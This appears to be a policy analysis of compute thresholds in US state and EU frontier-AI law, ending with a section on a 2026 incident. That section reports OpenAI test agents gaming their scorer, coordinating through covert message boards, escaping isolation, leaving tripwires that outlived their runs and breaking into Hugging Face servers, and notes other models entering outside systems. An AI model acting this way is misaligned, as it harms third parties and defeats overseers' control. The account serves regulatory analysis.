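California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

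New York adopted the same definition after amending its law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first of the three state laws to require yearly outside audits.

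Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in these states as well as elsewhere.

None of the three laws has a lower threshold for biological models. A frontier model must also have broad training data and a general design, so a model built only for biology would probably fall outside all three laws even if its developer used 10^27 operations. The laws are narrower here than the order Trump revoked.

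### What a small developer of a large model owes

A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases the model in California. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who raise concerns. But it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise any assessment of what the model could do.

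The duties in New York and Illinois are similar, though the start-up has less time to report an incident. In all three states, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not protect whistleblowers, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does.

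| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 2026 | 2027 | 2027, some in 2028 |
| **All frontier developers** | | | |
| Report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Large frontier developers only** | | | |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
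| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Registration with the state, and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest penalty for later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

In each state, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If the start-up never publishes its release report, it faces no fine under any of the three laws. Employees in California can sue the start-up for retaliation, but otherwise the laws rely heavily on its willingness to comply.

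All three states measure a developer's size by its revenue, not by how much money it has. A new laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend most of it on processors and still count as small because it has nothing to sell yet. Once sales begin, the heavier duties would not apply until the next calendar year. An established grocery retailer that trained a frontier model would count as large from the start because of its existing revenue.

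### What a large developer of a small model owes

These three state laws count revenue across affiliated companies, but revenue matters only once a company has started to train a model above the compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under them. It would still have none if it owned ten such models, which took 9 × 10^26 operations in total, because the laws do not add up compute across a company's models.

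If the company also has one frontier model, it must publish a framework and the other documents for that model. Its smaller models mostly remain exempt, because the requirements for frameworks, release reports and incident reports all refer to frontier models. California and Illinois encourage but don't require frontier developers to report incidents with other general-purpose models.

California's whistleblower rules are an exception because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any general-purpose model, without the 10^26 condition. They therefore protect a safety employee at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models. The Illinois rules use the narrower definition, so they might not protect the same employee.

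Two companies can also produce a frontier model between them without either clearly becoming a frontier developer. Suppose one company releases a model it trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Read literally, these definitions exclude both companies. The Illinois definition is shorter and leaves more room to hold the second company responsible.

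The definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident", so it may not cover smaller harms that together exceed those thresholds. If a model helped criminals steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the damage would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 2,000 separate incidents.

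### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. The Carnegie Endowment published their paper in July 2025, almost three months before California enacted SB 53, and they wrote it before Ball joined the White House science office. Their sample rule is based on spending rather than training compute. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

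One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming a worse measure. In 2025, industry observers estimated that refinement after the main training run used 10% to 20% of a model's total computation, compared with about 1% when governments first proposed compute thresholds. Models also perform better when they use more computation to answer. Deciding what to count is getting harder too. For example, training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law must specify whether the repeated work counts twice. The state laws count refinement but do not mention restarts or the computation used to generate training data.

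Their more important reason is that some dangers don't belong to any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples:

- A foreign government steals a valuable training method from a company with poor security.
- A company runs dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each well below any compute threshold.
- One model is a very capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model in the same company has that knowledge.
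- A company uses a model with harmful goals to train its other models or to monitor its security.

The last three are aggregate hazards, and the company is a natural unit for adding them up. Models can interact wherever their processors are, unlike one firm's tanks in two towns. A company's staff can also combine models that the company never releases.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation. Regulators approve drugs one by one, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug more dangerous. But a bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail, so many rules apply to the bank as a whole. AI models seem closer to the bank's products, since developers keep changing them and must defend them against new kinds of attack.

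Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in its models, whatever it calls the models. The state laws instead require developers to publish a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial, which leaves much of the decision to them.

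The paper describes a compromise in which one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company into scope. The state laws partly do this. They require large developers to describe their internal governance and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. But the framework's cybersecurity part covers unreleased model parameters, not secret training methods, and the framework doesn't require a company to assess what its smaller models could do together.

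### New firms and frugal firms

A spending threshold can miss a small or new company that builds something dangerous. At the price Heim and Koessler give, a company could train a frontier model for a small fraction of $1 billion. A specialised biological model could cost far less.

The table applies three of the rules to five invented companies. The executive order's column leaves out its cluster threshold.

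| Company | Largest model (operations) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Order 14110 | State laws | $1 billion spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Covered | All duties | Covered |
| New, well-funded laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | Covered | Light duties | Covered |
| Frugal start-up | 1.2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $200 million | Covered | Light duties | Not covered |
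| Technology giant with several mid-sized models | 6 × 10^25 | $50 billion | $2 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small biology firm | 10^24, biological data | $5 million | $20 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Every rule covers the established laboratory but misses at least one of the others. Only the revoked order would have covered the biology firm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach could cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. If only a manageable number of firms had such models, separate rules could apply to them. If more firms did, Ball and Ramakrishnan would still see strict limits on who may possess powerful models as a serious threat to liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close international coordination. They have more confidence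 in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They still want special rules for the largest developers because some risks would probably appear at those firms first.

They are less worried that a company would split itself up to keep each part below the spending threshold. Courts and bank regulators already know how to treat such parts as one company, and an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. The state laws close this loophole for revenue by including affiliates' revenue in the total.

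In the California expert report, Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based only on the developer, such as its size, because a large company from another industry may be trying out a modest model while a small specialist builds one of the most capable. They consider compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but think that for most purposes it works best combined with other measures.

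How a law combines its measures matters as much as which ones it picks. Adding a second threshold narrows coverage if a company must exceed both, but widens it if exceeding either is enough. Under SB 1047, a model had to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. The state laws use compute alone to decide who is covered, then add revenue to decide who has the full duties. This handles the frugal start-up better than a pure spending rule would, because the start-up must at least disclose its model and report incidents. An "either" rule, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as a possibility, would also cover the technology giant.

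Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Replacing it with AI spending would move the well-funded new laboratory into the upper tier, where it seems to belong. But revenue is a familiar figure in company accounts, while AI spending needs a new definition. The definition in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule depends partly on whether the company aims to match human thinking, which lawyers could dispute for years.

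By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, though it cannot change them itself. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will apply to them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can check whether it applies. Bommasani and colleagues also raised these concerns. New York's first report with recommendations is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, so the three states' definitions, now identical, may soon differ if California acts promptly.

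### Federal action

Congress had not enacted a frontier AI law by August 2026, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reviewed the field. ARI reported that Congress was considering many measures and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. It also reported that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). If that is accurate, the federal government had more power over individual models than any of the three states, but developers had no published threshold they could use to predict when the government would block a release.

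Lawfare reported that the executive branch was also considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law under government supervision. In the design Lawfare discusses, its rules would bind all frontier developers. Such a body could presumably revise technical definitions faster than a legislature, though critics fear that the industry would capture it.

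A federal law could replace much of what the states have done. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states let developers meet incident-reporting duties through an approved federal equivalent. Illinois will approve a federal equivalent only if it also requires independent audits of large developers.

A federal threshold, or a better state one, would not settle how much a covered company must do. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Under the state laws, a large developer chooses its own risk thresholds and precautions, publishes them and must then follow them. Seveso authorities can stop a site from opening if its safety report is seriously deficient, but none of the three laws gives officials a similar power over a model.

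## DeepSeek-V3 and other capable models trained below the thresholds

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored about as well as leading American models on many tests. Training it took roughly a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in three American states. Lawmakers in the EU and those states had expected the most capable models to be the ones that took the most computation to train.

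### Calculating the training run

DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain one block of parameters (an expert) that handles every token, plus 256 others, of which the model uses only eight for any given token. DeepSeek (2024) reports that V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and that the main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula counts the parameters that take part in the arithmetic, which gives:

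6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold, but most of that arithmetic never happened.

The hardware figures are consistent with the lower estimate. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million processor-hours for the main run, so under that estimate each processor averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second. That is plausible for a chip newer than the A100, whose theoretical limit is 312 trillion. Later training took another 124,000 processor-hours, which would raise the total to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the same speed.

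The EU's count would also include the computation DeepSeek used to generate private training data. Its models helped write the answers in a set of 1.5 million training examples. Even if each answer took 10,000 tokens from a model of V3's size, and DeepSeek threw away 99 answers for every one it kept, generating the data would have taken about 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the total.

DeepSeek estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is far below the full cost of developing the model. At the same cost per FLOP, training with 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million, more than twice Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $7 million.

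### How V3 compared with larger models

The best comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts V3's training compute at about a tenth of Llama 3's, so the larger model was well above the EU threshold. DeepSeek tested both, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training compute is not public. These are some of the scores, in percent:

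| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

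V3 beat or roughly equalled Llama on all five tests, but Claude scored higher on science and software, and GPT-4o scored higher on factual knowledge. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and newer models have long since surpassed all four. The scores are still good evidence that a model below 10^25 FLOP could match one well above it in late 2024. They are of little use for judging danger, because none of the tests measured how much a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

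DeepSeek also compared V3 and Llama before their final stage of training. Llama had a slightly lower prediction error on one large collection of text, at 0.542 against 0.548, but V3 scored 64.4% on a hard knowledge test, compared with Llama's 52.8%. In this comparison, lower prediction error did not correspond to greater capability, contrary to the assumption behind compute thresholds.

### Open-weight models in 2026

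V3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. The leading open-weight models have since become much bigger. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4.

Total size alone does not put a model above or below 10^25 FLOP, because the formula needs the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. The estimates below assume values for both, and take V4 to have 1.5 trillion parameters:

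| Model | Assumed share of parameters active | Assumed training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5.5%, as in V3 | 14.8 trillion, as for V3 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | 3% | 14.8 trillion | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 25 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Either model could be above or below the threshold. Developers have tended to train on more text over time, which makes totals above 10^25 more likely, but these are only rough guesses.

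Outsiders can calculate a model's training compute properly only when its developer publishes both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models, shows that DBRX, from the American company Databricks, has 36 billion active parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, which gives 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. For xAI's Grok-1, the list gives the active parameters but marks the training tokens as undisclosed.

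A model's absence from a public list of large models is weak evidence that it is below the threshold. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it reviewed every recent release from seven developers known to have enough hardware, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, but looked only briefly at other developers.

### Why a given amount of compute achieves more

Better algorithms are one reason capable models can be trained below the thresholds. Besides its mixture of experts, V3 used a method called multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of one. DeepSeek tested this by training pairs of smaller models on the same data, with and without the method. In the larger pair, the model trained with the method solved 53.7% of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 44.5% for the other, but scored about one point lower on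 general knowledge.

DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic in training V3, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. Each operation cost less but still counts as one FLOP, so some of DeepSeek's savings did not reduce the amount of computation a regulator would count.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

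One way to measure progress is to ask how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same prediction error. Another is to ask how much less a later model needs to match an earlier one's test scores. The second will usually give a higher figure, because it also credits better data, training on stronger models' answers, and practice on similar questions. The choice makes a huge difference to a fixed threshold. If an ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, these rates imply that it will later take:

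| Yearly improvement | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Even at the lowest rate, the training compute needed for this ability would fall well below 10^25 within a year. At the highest rate, it would fall below the EU's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models in about 14 months. It would be rash to extend the highest rate that far, because a developer catching up can learn from an existing model, and some of the gain may apply only to the tests used to measure it.

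A second reason is that developers train models on the outputs of stronger ones. When DeepSeek trained an earlier model, V2.5, on answers derived from R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, V2.5's score on MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%. All of V3's refinement after the main run, including training on such answers, took 5,000 processor-hours, or 0.2% of the total. That figure excludes the computation that went into R1.

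The better version of V2.5 also wrote longer answers, averaging 1,510 tokens on that test instead of 769, so it used about twice as much computation per question. Extra computation at inference is the third reason training totals understate what a model can do. DeepSeek found a smaller effect when V3 judged which of two answers was better. Taking the majority of six judgements instead of one raised its accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

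These effects can compound. DeepSeek publicly released R1 within weeks of V3, and Epoch AI credits R1 with matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost.

### A biological model with 10^24 FLOP

A general model such as V3 falls below the threshold because its developer trained it efficiently, while a specialised biological model may do so because its task takes less computation. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a Canadian AI developer, notes that biological and programming models have typically used less compute than large language models. If such a model is dangerous, its hazard is concentrated in a relatively small amount of compute.

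ESM3, a protein-design model, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That is a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a third of V3's total, but ten times the threshold for biological models in Biden's revoked order. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could use its power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. It points out that the AI Act's designation criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, and that peer-reviewed work presents ESM3 as a leading model for protein design.

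The Commission could designate ESM3 only if it accepted that the model is general-purpose, which is debatable. Training ESM3 took more than 10^23 FLOP, but the model does not produce the kinds of output that the Commission's indicator also requires, so its classification depends on whether its range of biological tasks is wide enough.

The danger ESM3 poses is much less certain than the amount of compute used to train it. Its ability to design proteins could help someone make a better medicine or a more harmful toxin. To estimate the danger, a regulator would need to know whether the model can design harmful proteins that work, how much it adds to what a specialist could do with other tools, and whether a user could make and spread the result. A high score for protein design doesn't establish any of this, so there is more reason to examine ESM3 than to assume it is dangerous.

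Biologists use general models as well as specialised ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 17% of biology preprints (papers released before peer review) acknowledge using a large language model, almost as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools. A lower threshold for biological models would not cover a general model that had learned the same skills.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy

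Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She doubts that the relationship between compute and risk is stable, and argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. She also finds that no policy explains why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number.

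In her account, some known harms do grow with scale. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to memorise and leak private data. But these effects already appear far below the thresholds, so they don't justify setting a threshold at 10^25.

Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that beat bigger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because compute also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. Many of her pairs also compare a newer model with an older one. These pairs support her claim that the relationship between compute and performance changes over time, but they don't show that compute is a poor guide to the performance of models released around the same time. V3 and Llama 3.1 405B,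 released five months apart, support her argument better than most of the examples she had in 2024.

Cohere's paper makes a similar case but is not independent support, since it draws heavily on Hooker's essay and she led the company's research arm. Cohere also sells AI models and has an interest in which ones governments regulate. The paper's most useful addition is its distinction between capability and risk. Two equally capable models may pose different risks because of their training data, safety training or where people use them. Cohere compares judging a model's risk by compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, which is the same for a refrigerator as for a loose live wire.

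The paper also contrasts compute with measures such as infant birth weight, which it describes as clearly and directly related to harm. Chemical law is a closer comparison, because the Seveso quantities for toxic substances are also crude, yet regulators have used them for decades to decide which sites need more scrutiny.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on much the same grounds, as a first filter, and argue that Hooker misjudges this role. They propose that cruder measures should have less burdensome and more reversible consequences. A developer might have to take a few precautions because of compute alone, but should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

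This answers the complaint that large models may be harmless, since a false alarm leads only to some testing. It is a weaker answer to concerns about dangerous small models, because nobody tests the models that the filter removes. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws partly cover such models, and that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. They also expect that if the link between compute and risk weakens, it will do so gradually. DeepSeek-V3 was released four months after the August 2024 version of their paper.

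*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some support them if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and others would use them only in combination with more direct measures of risk. The paper suggests studying how much predictive accuracy a measure gains for its extra cost, which would move the debate beyond lists of examples on either side.

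### Where new dangers appear first

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to Newsom's veto of SB 1047, makes a narrower claim about "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but some model may soon have. If these abilities appear first in the largest models, a regulator can test only those models and spare everyone else. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator can raise the threshold. On this view, it matters little that a small model can match last year's large one, because the regulator has already tested the large one.

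V3 is consistent with this. It reached GPT-4o's level about seven months after GPT-4o, so a regulator who had tested the larger models would already have known roughly what V3 could do. GPT-4 also provides some support for the claim. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, it was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It then led Epoch AI's index of general capability for about a year, longer than any model since.

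Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the next tenfold step, but it apparently did not take the lead on Epoch's index then. OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024, stayed at the top for a little over three months. Much of o1's advantage came from reasoning at length before it answered. Transformer had anticipated this problem and suggested that thresholds could also count reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or inference compute.

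In 2026 the companies with the most computing power were still generally ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Of the abilities compared, cyber capabilities are the most relevant to danger, and Epoch AI put that gap in October at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

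These gaps are between closed and open models, not large and small ones, and developers of closed models seldom disclose their training compute. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Size also seemed to help among open-weight models. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked K3, by far the largest of them, above every other open-weight model and behind only two closed ones, from Anthropic and OpenAI.

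Spending on compute covers much more than one training run. Epoch notes that a company with less compute also finds it harder to run experiments and serve users. The leaders may therefore be ahead because they can run more experiments, not because their final training runs are larger. That would be a reason to prefer rules based on a developer's total spending, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's, over a threshold for each model.

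On balance, the evidence supports a high threshold as a way to catch new abilities early, although o1 shows that the first model with a new ability may not have the largest training run. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that models below the threshold are safe. If the cyber gap stays at six to seven months, a regulator who finds a dangerous ability in a leading closed model has about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar skills. A threshold can provide that warning, but other rules would have to deal with what follows, a question Transformer's article deliberately leaves aside.

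A fixed threshold also becomes less useful for identifying the leading models as more models exceed it. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning warn that such growth could strain regulators' capacity. Hooker instead proposes a threshold that moves with the models released each year and applies to an index of several measures rather than compute alone. Cohere would set separate thresholds for different types of model, which could help with biology.

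An index that includes test results would probably have covered V3, but someone would have to test many models to find out which ones needed more testing. Like any relative threshold, it would also stop covering V3 once enough better models appeared. Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first measure and add others later, such as capability tests to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used ones.

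## The 2026 Hugging Face attack and the number of agents running

A trained model's training compute stays the same however many copies of it run. In July 2026, about 700 copies of two OpenAI models joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each copy was an agent, meaning it could use tools such as a command line to carry out a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI was testing the agents and had tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

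### The test and the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software. Some are unintentionally impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents all got software from the same internal store, and on 8 July one of them began using the store to leave messages for others. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three of its researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the main message board. By 13 July these agents had posted more than 70,000 messages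 and files. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

Most of this work aimed to fool the program that scored the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the codes that prove success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR believes OpenAI never set up such a check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers.

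Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on part of Hugging Face's live server system, reached some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first foothold to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It stopped the test, shut down the research model behind most of the activity and later halted that model's training. It is also restricting network access in its research systems, monitoring agents' reasoning more closely, changing how it trains models and centralizing incident response.

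### Whether the models were above the thresholds

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI calls the research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its description of the two models does not give their training compute.

Both are probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 30 models had passed that level by April 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model from a leading developer. It is less clear whether either exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations in the American state laws.

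If both models are above 10^25 floating-point operations, the EU threshold could only identify OpenAI as a developer of models that need testing, safeguards and incident reports, which it had already done. Those duties did not increase when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents instead of one. Training compute also could not show that OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

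Another difficulty is that OpenAI never released the research model. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk begin once a model is on the market (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Act exempts research but not testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a test and affects real systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubt that the Act covers such incidents, but a Commission official believes it could if the escape affects the EU market.

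*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The argument for the exemption is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already public.

### Would one agent have done the same?

Individual agents made some of the most important discoveries. METR found that one agent obtained working Hugging Face credentials and, the next day, discovered the first weakness that the others used. A different agent then ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusion to one instance of the research model. A persistent enough agent might therefore have broken in alone, given enough time.

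Events in May suggest that cooperation helped agents reach the internet. On 8 May, before agents had begun leaving one another notes, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach it and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using information from an earlier message board. However, the agents had different tasks and more of them had tried by then, so this is not a controlled comparison.

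METR also thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, agents left automatic tripwires that sent information about the scorer back to the board after their own runs had ended. A lone agent would have had nobody to receive it. But these milestones concern the attempts to fool the scorer, not the break-in. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and METR cannot say how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warns that those agents may have made the group look more impressive than it was.

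The number of agents can matter even if they never communicate. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx attributes these to a configuration error that left the tests connected to the internet, and says the models got in through weak passwords or unprotected access points. At that rate, about one incident in 47,000 runs, a developer that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 2% chance of at least one incident, and one that ran 100,000 would have about an 88% chance. This assumes the runs are independent, which is doubtful when they share a configuration error.

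Better containment would have prevented much of the danger in both cases. At OpenAI, the shared software store let agents cooperate as well as escape. It turned 1,200 agents that would otherwise have been more like separate small hazards into an aggregate hazard, roughly as domino effects link neighbouring chemical sites.

### Evidence from other groups of agents

A second group of agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents stored results and left answers and clues for agents that arrived later. Some also tried to get around their restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site.

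This group was more than twice as large as the one on the July message board, but TNW reports that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The number of agents was therefore a poor indicator of the damage.

OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed at a fairly constant rate, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common. OpenAI believes the behaviour began because it trains models to cooperate through an approved tool, and they learned to cooperate in other ways too. METR notes reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

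These cases make it unlikely that the July incident was a one-off, but they don't show how danger grows with the number of agents. Finding that out would require experiments in which researchers gave the same task to groups of agents of different sizes, with and without a way to communicate.

### What regulators could count instead

As Ansari found, the EU AI Act and similar regimes attach duties to training compute and none to inference. A regulator that wanted to measure use could choose from several counts:

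| Count | In the July incident | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Probably tiny compared with training | Whether the use is harmful |
| Agents running at once | Up to tens of thousands | Whether they can work together |
| Permissions | No direct internet access | Access that agents gain for themselves |
| Users | A few OpenAI staff for the main model | Danger from internal use |

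Inference compute is less useful here than it sounds. METR says that individual agents' records often ran to many millions of tokens. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents processed 5 million tokens, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, the total is:

2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^6 × 1,200 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 0.01% of 10^25 FLOP. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, it would be only about 1%. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover a great deal of harmless work, including METR's investigation. OpenAI eventually let METR's researchers use up to 400 million tokens a minute to analyse the records. At that rate, in 15 minutes they could have processed as many tokens as all the agents in this example.

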